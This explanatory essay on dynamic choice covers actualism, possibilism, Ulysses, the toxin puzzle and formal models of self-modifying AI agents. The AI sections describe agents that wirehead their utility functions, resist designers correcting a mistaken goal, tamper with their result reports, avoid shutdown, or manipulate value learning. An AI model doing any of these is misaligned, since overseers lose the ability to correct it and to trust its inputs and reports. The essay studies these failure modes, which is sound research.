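Most of this debate assumes there is a settled fact about what the agent would do. Cohen and Timmerman reject that assumption in *Probabilism* because they think a free choice requires an open future, with no truth beforehand about how the agent will choose. They allow that each choice can have a probability, and argue that the agent ought to take whichever first act has the highest expected value.

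Their example is Stella, who has to give a patient two injections. Both together will cure him, but the first alone will harm him. If she gives the first, there is a 0.1 chance that she will give the second.

| | Both injections | None | First only | Expected value of giving the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first alone would kill him | 10 | 0 | −10,000 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999 |
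| He will die anyway unless cured | 10 | −9,999 | −10,000 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−10,000) = −8,999 |

In the first row, Stella should give no injection, since 0 is better than −8,999. In the second row, she should give the first injection, since −8,999 is better than −9,999. Cohen and Timmerman think people lean towards actualism in cases like the first and towards possibilism in cases like the second, and that their own view explains why both reactions seem right. An actualist who was certain that Stella would never give the second injection would have to advise against the first injection in both rows, while a possibilist would have to recommend it in both.

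The calculation expands the one-step formula with a q of 0.1. It doesn't depend on their view of free will, because an agent can be unsure of what it will do even if the answer is already settled. But their probabilities are objective chances, while the formula uses the agent's own estimates. If Stella wrongly thought she had no chance of giving the second injection, letting the patient die would have the higher expected utility under the formula in the second row too. The view also only partly answers the possibilist complaint about excuses, since Procrastinate would still have to decline.

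### Ulysses and three ways to choose

Economists came to a similar question in the 1950s, when Robert Strotz studied people whose preferences change as time passes. Procrastinate may be one of them. Suppose writing takes effort worth −4 to her on the day and brings satisfaction worth 6 a month later, and she counts everything in the future at half its value. Well beforehand, both lie in the future, so writing is worth half of 6 − 4, which is 1. On the day, the effort counts in full and the satisfaction still counts half, so writing is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and she puts it off.

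*Revealed preferences for dynamically inconsistent models* (2023) treats such a person as two agents. The first chooses an action, and the second sees it and then chooses its own. A *naive* first agent picks the plan it likes best, without realizing that the second may not follow it. A *sophisticated* first agent works out how the second will respond.

The classic example is Ulysses. His ship will pass an island where the Sirens' song makes anyone who hears it want to stay forever. He can have the crew tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home, or he can sail untied and choose again once he has heard the song. In the illustrative figures below, the first column gives his utilities before he sets out, and the second gives his utilities at square 2.

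```

before    after

sailing   the song

[1] ─┬─ be tied to the mast, reach home ──────────     6
     │
     └─ sail untied ── [2] ─┬─ sail on home ──────    10         3
                            │
                            └─ stay for ever ─────     0         8
```

In the first column, the tree has the same numbers as Procrastinate's. If Ulysses is naive, he supposes that he can follow any path through the tree, so he aims for the 10, sails untied and ends up staying on the island. If he is sophisticated, he uses backward induction with a different set of utilities at each square. He predicts that at square 2 he will compare 8 with 3 and stay. Staying is worth 0 by his present utilities, so he has the crew tie him up.

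A third way is *resolute* choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defended in 1990. A resolute agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and then carries it out, even if it would make the second choice differently when considering it afresh.

| How Ulysses chooses | Expected at square 2 | Value of sailing untied | Result, by his first utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naively | He will do what he now prefers | 10 | Stays for ever: 0 |
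| With sophistication | He will do what he then prefers | 0 | Is tied up and gets home: 6 |
| Resolutely | He will keep to his plan | 10 | Sails home untied: 10, if he keeps to it |

Naive choice resembles possibilism, since both value the first action by the best action that could follow it. But the naive chooser is wrong about what she will do later, whereas a possibilist may know that Procrastinate won't write and still think that she ought to accept. Sophisticated and resolute choosers can both predict their own choices correctly. They disagree about how to choose at square 2, which changes what each should predict at square 1.

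The agent that bought a key and then left the box for the chest was also naive. If it had predicted that it would go to the chest, it would have calculated that the key would gain it nothing within its two-step horizon, and it would have taken the coin first, even without a longer horizon.

People rarely seem to choose like the sophisticated Ulysses. In an experiment reported in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (2007), most subjects were either naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive, and very few were sophisticated. This result isn't evidence about how people should choose.

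A naive agent can, however, become sophisticated by thinking about its own behaviour. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) studies agents that must decide when to stop, such as investors choosing when to sell. At first the agent works out the best strategy afresh at each point, ignoring that it will do the same later. It then revises its strategy to account for the resulting behaviour, and after several rounds it reaches the sophisticated strategy. The more the agent distorts probabilities, the more rounds it needs. Ulysses would need only one, because he asks for the rope once he notices that his naive plan leaves him on the island.

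An agent often can't follow the tree to its end. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) considers agents that cut the tree short and give a subjective value to each part they leave out. If Ulysses stopped his analysis at square 2, he would have to give that square a value, which could be 10 if he assumed his best continuation or 0 if he assumed his likely one.

### Can an agent simply be resolute?

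Resolute choice gives Ulysses the best outcome if he can carry it out. McClennen described it as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* calls its psychological feasibility a fundamental problem. Sophisticated choice avoids this problem because it corresponds to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so no later self has a reason to depart from the plan.

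There is also a conceptual objection to choosing against one's preferences to follow an old plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to "defy the very notion of preference". If Ulysses cares about keeping his commitments, his utilities should already reflect that. At square 2, staying is better than sailing on by 5. If breaking his plan would lower his utility by more than 5, he would sail on, but he would then be doing what he prefers at that point, and a sophisticated Ulysses would have predicted it.

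According to the same entry, resolute choice doesn't, strictly speaking, apply to Ulysses, because the song changes his attitudes. Defenders of resolute choice usually have in mind an agent whose preferences don't change over time but violate Independence, one of the conditions behind expected utility. Roughly, Independence requires that when two options share an outcome with the same probability, the shared part not affect which option one prefers. Someone who violates this condition can plan a second action and then prefer a different one on reaching it, merely because chance has ruled out some of the other outcomes.

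Peter Hammond turned this into an argument for expected utility. He showed that, among agents that use sophisticated choice, only those that maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule can plan to follow whichever path through a tree they rank highest at the start. So an agent that meets these conditions and keeps its utilities would gain nothing from being resolute. McClennen avoided Hammond's conclusion by rejecting sophisticated choice.

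### What an intention adds

A person who wants to influence her own later choice usually forms an intention. If Procrastinate intends to write the review, she is more likely to write it, so she might conclude that she should form whatever intentions would be useful to have. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, forming the useful intention seems impossible.

In Kavka (1983), *The Toxin Puzzle*, a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether someone has the intention, and anyone who does will have the money in the bank by the next morning and can keep it without drinking the toxin.

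Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars, but by the afternoon the money has either arrived or not, and drinking can only make them ill. Someone who sees this tonight expects not to drink, and so does not intend to. Planning to form the intention now and reconsider after midnight doesn't work either, because a person with that plan does not intend to drink. Kavka also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or signing a contract that gives one's savings to a hated political party if one doesn't drink.

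Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. He regards them as dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. The million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but not to drink it. Similarly, someone can't come to believe something just because they would benefit from believing it. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, notes that philosophers still disagree about which constraints on intention the puzzle reveals.

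This helps to explain why intending is easier for Procrastinate. If she accepts, she will have a good reason to write, because otherwise the book will go unreviewed. So she can sincerely intend to write. But she may not act on that reason, so she should ask how much the intention would raise her chance of writing. If it would raise the chance from 0.1 to 0.7, accepting is worth 7 and she should accept. If the chance would rise only to 0.3, she should decline.

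She could also change her later incentives, which journals allow even though Kavka's rules forbid it. Suppose she could promise a colleague a finished draft by Friday, and that this would make her 95% likely to write but lower her utility by 1 because she would lose some freedom. Accepting and promising would then have an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5. Actualists and possibilists should both be content with this, since the book will probably get its review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a similar example of someone who can't save for retirement and signs up for automatic deductions with a penalty for withdrawal.

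David Gauthier and McClennen think that a rational person could win the million without tricks. They hold that rationality means deliberating in the way that serves one best, rather than always picking the act that serves one best. Let the money be worth 100 and the illness −1. Someone who always picks the best act won't drink, so they can't form the intention and end with 0. Someone who keeps to plans that were worth adopting forms the intention, drinks and ends with 99. Gauthier adds a condition, which Mintoff quotes in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, that keeping the commitment must leave the person better off than if they had never made it. Drinking meets this condition because 99 is more than 0. If the illness turned out to be worth −200, drinking would leave the person at −100, and the commitment would lapse.

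Many philosophers find it absurd to call drinking rational when the money is already in the bank. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects two arguments that drinking is rational because intending to drink is. One is based on promises to oneself and the other on Gauthier's idea of self-interest. The figure of 99 shows that it is advantageous to be the kind of person who drinks, but not that drinking is the better choice in the afternoon, when the same person could have 100 by not drinking.

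Michael Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives intentions a more ordinary role, which is to help people with limited time for thinking coordinate with others and with themselves. Plans help only if people don't constantly reopen them, so people should be reluctant to reconsider their intentions. Much of this reluctance comes from habit, without any fresh deliberation. If Procrastinate has set aside Tuesday for the review, she doesn't need to reconsider on Tuesday morning, when her bias towards the present would lead her to the wrong answer about whether writing is worthwhile.

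Bratman also thinks that, other things being equal, people should not abandon a plan if they will regret having done so when the plan ends. Someone who raids their retirement savings every month will regret it, so they should stick to their plan to save. In the toxin case, a person who took the million and didn't drink the toxin would have little to regret the next day. Bratman can therefore hold that people should stick to their plans when tempted, without holding that anyone should drink the toxin.

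In work from 2014 and 2018, Bratman moved away from the idea that resolve means acting against one's present preferences. He suggested that when rationality requires someone to stick to a plan, it may also put pressure on them to change those preferences. This brings his view closer to sophisticated choice, since an agent whose preferences changed this way would want to carry out the plan.

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans matter so much here. Suppose you take a break from writing a memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never ruin the memo, but enough extra seconds will. They argue that you need to go back to work at some acceptable point, although browsing a little longer might always seem slightly better. You need not have decided on that point in advance. Similarly, Procrastinate could finish her review without ever having set aside Tuesday, as long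 as she stopped putting it off in time. But when she decides whether to accept, she still needs to know how likely she is to stop in time.

### Why the key causes no dispute

In the original key-and-box example, all these views support buying the key, because an agent that has the key will want to open the box and will do so. An actualist sets q to 1 and values the key at 9. A possibilist also values it at 9, because that is the value of the best available series of acts. Securitists support buying it because an agent that decides now to buy the key and open the box will do both.

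Naive and sophisticated choosers also agree, because the agent has the same utilities at both squares, so the move it now wants to make at step 2 is the one it will want to make then. A resolute agent therefore faces no temptation to abandon its plan. The agent can easily intend to open the box, because the prize is a reason to open it as well as a reason to intend to.

The views differ only when the later self would choose something other than the best option. One example is the distractible agent, which opens the box one time in five. Actualists value its key at 1 and tell it to take the coin, while possibilists still value the key at 9. Securitists would first ask whether a firm decision today could raise q above 0.3.

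Textbook sophistication gives the wrong forecast for this agent because it assumes that the later self will do what it then prefers. The distractible agent still prefers the prize while it is wandering off, so to value the key correctly it has to predict its lapses as well as its preferences.

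## What if the first action changes the agent that acts next?

The Sirens' song would change what Ulysses wanted, so he had to predict how he would choose once his desires had changed. Other first actions also change the agent that makes the second choice. Someone may take a drug that dulls their ambition, and a program that can edit its own code may replace the goal its programmers gave it.

A formula for valuing such an action has to specify whose utility function scores the results and whose decision rule picks the later actions. If the agent stays the same, both belong to that agent, and the formula can leave this implicit. If the agent changes, they can belong to different versions of the agent. A sophisticated Ulysses, for example, scores the voyage by his initial utilities but predicts his second choice from the utilities he will have later.

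### Three value functions

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent whose every action has two parts. One part affects the world, such as buying a key. The other chooses the utility function the agent will have at the next step, and the agent can stay as it is by choosing its present one again. In another version of the model, it chooses its next policy directly. Everitt and colleagues define three ways to value an action *a* after a history h:

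```
hedonistic:  Q(h, a) = Σ_e P(e|h, a) × [ u_next(h, a, e) + γ × V(π_now,  h, a, e) ]
ignorant:    Q(h, a) = Σ_e P(e|h, a) × [ u_now(h, a, e)  + γ × V(π_now,  h, a, e) ]
realistic:   Q(h, a) = Σ_e P(e|h, a) × [ u_now(h, a, e)  + γ × V(π_next, h, a, e) ]
```

Here u_now is the agent's present utility function and u_next is the one that *a* installs. V is the value of everything that follows if the policy in brackets picks the later actions. The ignorant and realistic agents still score those later steps by u_now, while the hedonistic agent scores each step by the utility function it will have just after that step.

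Suppose γ is 1 and the key-and-box agent also has a switch at step 1, but not at step 2. Flipping it carries no penalty and installs a utility function that assigns 10 to every step, whatever happens. An agent with that utility function has no reason to prefer any of the five moves at step 2, so suppose it picks one at random and opens the box one time in five.

| First action | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
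|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin, leave the switch | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Take the coin, flip the switch | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Buy the key, leave the switch | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Buy the key, flip the switch | 20 | 9 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent flips the switch, because its new utility function will give both steps a 10. After that, the agent doesn't care whether it has the coin or the key.

The ignorant agent buys the key and assumes that its present policy will then open the box, however the switch is set. It therefore expects 9 either way and is indifferent to flipping the switch. If it flips the switch, its original utility function would value the result at only 1 on average.

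The realistic agent correctly predicts that flipping the switch would lower q from 1 to 0.2 and the key's value from 9 to 1, so it leaves the switch alone. The calculation is the same expansion over second actions as before, except that q now depends on how the agent changes itself.

The hedonistic agent would be indifferent to a switch that changed only its policy, for example by making it nap at step 2. Because its utility function would stay the same, its formula would be identical to the ignorant agent's and give 9 for either setting.

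### When each agent rewrites itself

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each of these agents. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to install, at every step, the utility function that gives everything the highest rating. In their model the highest rating is 1 per step, so the total is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9, which is the most any policy could produce. The result holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later actions, because those actions no longer affect the score. The rewritten agent might not mind being shut down, but in the worst case it would care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect ratings, and people could find it hard to stop.

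An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in what they install. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore rewrite itself in any way, including one that wrecks its own circuits.

The theorem about realistic agents is more reassuring. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function. Suppose a new policy would do worse after one of the observations the agent might make next. It can't make up for this by doing better after other observations, because the current policy is optimal. The agent gives every observation some positive probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value and the agent won't install it. For example, a switch that made the agent nap only on rainy days would lower the key's value by 10 times the chance of rain. The same reasoning applies at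 each later step.

Bill Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent rewrites itself only when this is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues observe that his result holds for ignorant agents too. In the table, the ignorant agent's two best options tie at 9, so under Hibbard's rule it would leave the switch alone even though it doesn't understand what the switch does. A bonus of 0.1 for flipping would be enough to make it flip the switch and ruin itself, whereas the realistic agent would refuse any bonus below 8.

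A realistic agent can favor some changes to itself. The distractible agent, which opens the box one time in five, could use the same formula to value a cure for its distraction. With the cure, buying the key is worth 9. Without it, the best option is the coin, worth 2, so the cure is worth 7. The theorem assumes an agent that already chooses perfectly, so it doesn't predict this.

That starting point is a serious restriction, because *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee fails for agents with bounded rationality. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite would do, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on which rewrites it has made. Like the agreement between backward induction and choosing a whole policy, the theorem covers only situations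 the agent actually reaches.

Even when the theorem applies, its conclusion isn't always welcome. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist having it corrected. If they made the agent occasionally explore at random, it may remove that behavior, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with what it observes. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that discovers a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. A realistic version wouldn't use the command, because its later self would stop trying to win. But it might alter the software that reports the results of its games, since its present utility function scores those reports. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* analyses agents that corrupt their own inputs.

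### The numbered agents and the Simpleton Gambit

Similar distinctions had come up on the discussion forum LessWrong. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch adapted AIXI to use a utility function instead of rewards. Heinisch imagines a screen that displays the agent's goals, which may change over time. The post defines Agents 1, 2 and 3, and a commenter proposed what became Agent 4.

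| Agent | Whose goals score the future? | Closest value function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those on the screen now, which it assumes will stay there | Ignorant |
| 2 | At each step, those on the screen at that step | Hedonistic |
| 3 | Those on the screen at the very end | Hedonistic |
| 4 | Those on the screen now, though it expects later goals to pick later actions | Realistic |

Heinisch tests the first three on the *Simpleton Gambit*, a bargain that Orseau and Ring devised in 2011. An agent that accepts receives the highest possible utility from then on, but becomes a Simpleton, which takes the same default action for ever.

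According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility maximiser would agree to become a Simpleton because the deal brings a larger reward than anything else it could do. The danger is that the agent may be mistaken about the offer, and a Simpleton can do nothing to recover. In Heinisch's version, the agent's goals change so that everything is perfect by the new goals. Whether this counts as a reward depends on whether it is judged by the agent's original goals or its new ones.

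Agent 3 always accepts, because only its final goals count. Agent 2 weighs the immediate loss, measured by its present goals, against the perfect ratings it would get later. Suppose it would lose 15 points today by accepting, and would otherwise average 4 points a day, where the maximum is 10. Accepting would gain it 6 points on each later day, so it accepts if there are at least three days left after today. Heinisch compares this to people who choose bliss over the power to achieve more, particularly when they don't expect to achieve much anyway. Agent 1 has trouble seeing how the change would affect its later decisions, so its future looks much the same to it whether it accepts or refuses.

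Heinisch rejected Agent 1 for planning to take opportunities that it predictably won't take, and Agent 3 for changing its goals whenever it can. That left Agent 2, and Heinisch invited the post's readers to find flaws in that agent. One reader replied that Agent 2 would steer towards goals that are easy to satisfy, and Heinisch agreed that it would probably take the Gambit, depending on the stakes and the time remaining.

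In another example from the comments, the agent doesn't choose the change. The agent sends A or B, and then sends A or B again. Between the two moves, a program alters the agent's goals in a way the agent can foresee.

| Moves | Value by its goals at step 1 | Value by its goals at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 10 | −1 |
| A, then B | −1 | 10 |
| B, then A | 0 | 0 |
| B, then B | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 sends A because it expects to send A again and get 10. Its altered self sends B instead, which is worth −1 by its original goals. Agents 2 and 3 also send A, but they do so knowing that their later goals will value A followed by B at 10. Agent 4 realises that its later self will send B whatever happens, so it sends B now and gets 1, the best result still available by its present goals. The commenter who proposed Agent 4 described it as a set of agents, one for each possible utility function,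 that use game theory with each other. Agent 4 would also refuse Heinisch's version of the Gambit, because it currently places no value on the perfect ratings it would give after its goals changed.

### Goals that the agent learns

An agent that always judges by its present goals seems unable to learn better ones. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed *value learners*, which start out uncertain about what their utility function should be and treat some of their experience as evidence about it. If h is a complete history, including everything the agent will do and observe, a value learner scores its next action as

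EU(a) = Σₕ P(h|a) × Σᵤ P(u|h) × u(h)

The inner sum averages over possible utility functions u, weighted by the probability of each given that history. The outer sum is the one-step formula with whole histories as its outcomes. The agent's later actions are part of each history, so P(h|a) has to include a probability for each of them. If the only possible utility function were the one in the key-and-box example, the equation would give 10q − 1 for the key.

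The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that delivers sandwiches. The drone should go wherever the customer is, either home or work, and assigns each a probability of 1/2. It can find out which is correct at a small loss of utility. Suppose a correct delivery has utility 1, a wrong one has utility 0, and finding out subtracts 0.1.

If the drone doesn't find out where the customer is, its expected utility is 0.5. If it scored outcomes by its present half-and-half mixture of goals, finding out would seem pointless, because either destination would still score 0.5, minus 0.1 for finding out. Dewey's equation instead uses the probabilities the drone will have at the end of each history. By then it will know where the customer is, so finding out is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, provided the drone then flies there. If it would choose a destination at random, P(h|a)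 should reflect that, and finding out would be worth only 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The hedonistic agent flipped the switch because it scored by later goals. A value learner avoids this because its designers fix the rule P(u|h) in advance, and only evidence that counts under the rule can change the weights. Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the inner sum is itself a single utility function of the history, which never changes. The drone has always wanted to deliver the sandwich to wherever the customer is, and it learns only where that is. If a realistic drone instead started with the goal of flying to the home, and its designers planned to overwrite that goal later, it would have a reason to block the overwriting.

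The rule still has to be well designed. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) observes that an agent already has values while it is learning new ones, so it may try to manipulate what it learns. If flying home used less fuel, the drone might bribe a neighbour to say the customer was at home. A sound rule would give no weight to testimony the drone had paid for, leaving the probability at 0.5. Armstrong shows that the problem can be fully solved for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though he thinks this design may be too restrictive.

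An agent that uses approximations can again have a reason to rewrite its later self. *Value learners & wireheading* describes an agent that looks only N steps ahead and wants its next self to look only N − 1 steps ahead, so that both consider the same stretch of time. The earlier agent that left the box for the chest was in this position. If it had foreseen at step 1 that it would leave the box, it would have wanted to make its later self ignore the chest, since the key would then be worth 9 over the two steps it counted. That change would leave it with 9 in all, 13 less than if it had counted all three steps from the start.

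### Learning the value of later actions from the past

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) describes a self-modelling agent that learns from experience how well things tend to go after an improvement, rather than reasoning through its later choices. Hibbard's reason is that a limited agent can't calculate what it would do if it were cleverer, because the calculation would require the cleverness it lacks.

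At time t, the agent looks back at each earlier step i and works out how much utility followed:

value(i) = [u(hᵢ) + γ u(hᵢ₊₁) + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱ u(hₜ)] / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

The division makes short and long stretches comparable. Suppose γ is 0.5, buying a key had a utility of 0, and opening the box at the next step, the latest so far, had a utility of 1. The value of buying the key is then (0 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.67. If the agent had taken a nap instead of opening the box, that value would be 0.

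The agent adds these values to its record of what it has observed and looks for the program that best explains the whole record, favouring short programs. It then uses that program to predict the value r that would follow each action open to it:

EU(a) = Σᵣ P(r|h, a) × r

The agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The equation has no term for a second action because the values the agent learned from already reflect what it usually does next. If we ignore the discounting and the division, an agent that had opened the box with four of its last ten keys would have recorded 9 four times and −1 six times. It would predict 3 for the next key, the same as the earlier calculation with q = 0.4.

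The agent therefore makes no assumption about its later form. If its results have improved after each increase in memory, it can predict that another increase will help, without knowing which choices the larger agent would make. Hibbard compares this to estimating how well a chess program will play from the number of moves it searches ahead. The weakness is that the agent needs relevant experience, and it may have none with a rewrite that nobody has tried. Hibbard notes, however, that a model that also covers other agents could learn from their experience.

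A separate problem is whose utility function should score the past. Hibbard wants the agent to use its model of people to predict how they would score it. If the agent used the ratings people would give after its action, it could gain by making them easier to please. If it always used ratings from one fixed date, but its design told it to keep them up to date, it would have a reason to remove the updating. Hibbard lets the ratings change, but gives a value of 0 to any past action that raised them by changing the people. The agent detects this by comparing how people before and after the action would rate the same events. If the rating rises from 5 to 7, the people must have changed. Hibbard doesn't expect a proof that this method will prevent manipulation, because its success depends on how well the model generalises from past actions to future ones.

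### Choosing the whole program

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, go further and treat everything the agent will become as part of the world. They reach their formula in stages. At first the agent picks both an action and the program it will run next. Then they let the environment read and alter the agent's program and memory. Finally, they have the environment run the program as well, so the agent can use only the time and memory its surroundings provide. By this stage, separate actions and observations have dropped out of the formula, leaving a sequence of agent states π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on:

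```
π*  =  argmax_{π_1 of length at most l}  V(π_1)

V(π_1..π_t)  =  Σ_{π_{t+1}} P(π_{t+1} | π_1..π_t) × [ γ_{t+1} × u(π_1..π_{t+1}) + V(π_1..π_{t+1}) ]
```

P is the probability that the environment produces the agent's next state, given its states so far, and l is the number of bits available for the initial program. Bellman's equation takes a new maximum at every step, but this formula maximizes only once, over the initial program, and averages over everything after that. Orseau and Ring conclude that only whoever writes the initial program makes a genuine choice.

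Suppose a designer has three programs for a robot that will face the coin, the key and the box. Damp sometimes ruins the reminder in the longest program.

| Program | Length | Chance of opening the box | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the coin | 20 bits | None | 2 |
| Buy the key | 40 bits | 0.2 | 1 |
| Buy the key and keep a reminder | 60 bits | 0.9 | 8 |

The designer should install the program with the reminder if there is room for 60 bits, and the coin program if there is room for only 50. Using Savage's method of choosing a whole policy, the designer would assume that the robot carries out "buy the key, then open the box". Orseau and Ring's formula scores each program by what it would actually lead to, including lapses, damage and any later rewriting.

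The proposal answers both questions about a changing agent. The function u scores the whole future, and later actions come from whatever the program has become by then. The program needn't contain u. In one example, the agent is a pattern of cells in a simulated grid, and u is 1 for as long as a particular part of the pattern, its "heart", survives. The best starting pattern is the one whose heart is expected to last longest, whether or not anything in the pattern represents that aim.

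Orseau and Ring say that this also avoids the problem of an agent having to reason about its own reasoning. Their formula ranks programs by their results, and the best program will reason about itself as much as is useful in its environment. But ranking the programs requires knowing how the world would treat every candidate, and they admit that they "greatly lack insight" into those probabilities. Hibbard objects that the framework gives no way to calculate them, so it can describe almost any changing agent but can't be used to build one.

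The formula also doesn't specify how a program that is already running should pick its successor. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) contrast AIXI, which assumes its future versions will maximise expected utility, with a program in Orseau and Ring's framework, which would have to convince itself that its successors will behave well, even if they are more powerful than it is. They show that an agent that demands a formal proof of this may be unable to approve even obviously safe changes.

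## Can an agent predict its own choices at all?

The value of the key depends on q, the probability that the agent will open the box once it has the key. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that someone deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing between. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. If that held for an agent's future choices as well as its present ones, there would be no q to put into the one-step formula. A program that can read its own code faces a separate difficulty, because what it proves about its own choice can lead it to choose badly.

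### Betting on one's own act

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that people choosing between options aren't certain which one they will take. The strong thesis, which Spohn and Levi defend, is that people making a choice assign no probabilities to their options. The best-known arguments for the strong thesis concern bets.

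Philosophers often measure probabilities by bets. Suppose a bet pays 200 if it rains, and someone is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90. Their probability of rain is then the price divided by the prize, 90/200, or 0.45.

Spohn argued that this ratio means nothing when the bet is on one's own act. Suppose a reliable agent is choosing between the key, worth 9, and the coin, worth 2, and a bookmaker offers bets that pay if it takes the coin. One bet costs 10 and pays 18. The agent should accept it and take the coin, for a total of 2 + 8 = 10. Another bet costs 5 and pays 9, which is the same ratio, but winning it would bring the total to only 2 + 4 = 6, so the agent should refuse it and buy the key. Since the agent cares about the gain and not the ratio, no ratio makes a bet on the coin fair, and so we can't infer a probability from the bets.

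Levi (2007) restates his own version in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Suppose the bookmaker offers a bet that pays 10 if the agent buys the key. Accepting the bet and buying the key is better than buying the key alone if the bet costs less than 10, and no worse if it costs exactly 10, so the fair price is 10. If probabilities match fair prices, the agent must be certain that it will buy the key. But Levi also holds that an act isn't open to someone who is certain they won't do it. The coin would then no longer be an option, nor would any inferior option in any decision, and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent should assign a probability to buying the key.

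Rabinowicz replies that an agent can be willing to accept the bet and buy the key without being willing to accept the bet by itself. Suppose the agent thinks it 90% likely that it will buy the key after accepting. A bet that costs 10 and pays 10 if it does then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Levi answers that this doubt cannot arise in his example, because accepting the bet and buying the key is a single option under the agent's control. He argues that someone who doubts that they will carry it out is predicting instead of deliberating.

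Rabinowicz concedes that people have no betting rates for the acts they are currently choosing between. He concludes that probabilities and betting rates need not match. Even with ordinary events, being offered a bet can change how likely the event seems, because the person offering it may know something. He also describes an arrangement that would avoid giving the agent a motive to choose either way. The agent agrees to either buy or sell the bet at a stated price, with no idea which the other party will demand. If its probability of buying the key is 0.7 and the prize is 10, a price of 7 makes both sides of the bet worth 0. At a price of 6, the agent would lose 1 on average if it had to sell. A cautious agent that judges each offer by its worst expected value would therefore accept only the price of 7, which would reveal its probability. Rabinowicz admits that agents are rarely this uncertain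 about what the other party will demand.

### Impossible, or only useless?

Spohn has a simpler argument, which he thinks makes the strong thesis so intuitively plausible. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so they don't need its probability. Rabinowicz answers that it would be odd to discard a probability that rests on good evidence just because deliberation has begun. The probability can also save time, since an act that looks both unattractive and unlikely may not deserve much thought.

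Levi's 2007 paper takes a more moderate position than the slogan suggests. He claims that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own choices are a "useless epiphenomenon" during deliberation, because the agent can't use them to calculate expected values without making the theory of choice empty. He doesn't claim that assigning them is incoherent in itself.

James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, thinks that Levi's argument relies on a faulty way of measuring belief. Joyce holds that agents need beliefs about what they will do in order to be agents at all, although these beliefs don't justify the act. Liu and Price argue in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that much of this dispute is about words, and that Joyce's position is effectively Levi's once one allows for how Joyce uses "belief", "intention" and "prediction".

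In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the thesis outright and suggests several theoretical uses for the probabilities it rules out. Hájek points out that if the thesis were true, people would have gaps in their probabilities whenever they deliberated rationally. These gaps would threaten the usual definition of P(o|a) as the probability that o and a both happen, divided by the probability of a. The one-step formula uses P(o|a) for every option, but the ratio would be undefined for buying the key if that choice had no probability.

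Rabinowicz thinks the formula works whether or not an agent can assign probabilities to the options it is choosing between. An agent can have a probability for getting the prize if it buys the key without having one for buying the key, provided that the missing probabilities could be filled in consistently. This seems right for the key, because the calculation doesn't use the probability of buying it.

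Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, explains that a prediction can seem to rule out a choice because people confuse being certain of an outcome with having no control over it. Someone with a 30% chance of developing a genetic illness, whatever they do, is uncertain about the outcome but has nothing to decide. Someone who is sure they will marry their partner still has to make the decision, and the marriage depends on it. Hieronymi also imagines a person who doesn't yet see for themselves why they should adopt a child, but believes a close friend's prediction that they will. They don't need to set the prediction aside as they gradually find the reasons convincing.

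### The second choice is not yet up for decision

Levi limited his thesis to the choice an agent is making now. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi allows that someone at the first stage of a problem "might very well assign credal probabilities" to their choices at the second, regarding them as they would another person's choices. The agent in the key-and-box problem can therefore assign a value to q at step 1 without violating the thesis, because it isn't yet deciding whether to open the box. Levi used the same distinction against Hammond's defence of expected utility. He denies that choosing a whole strategy is equivalent to choosing step by step, because at the start the agent can choose its first act but only predict its second.

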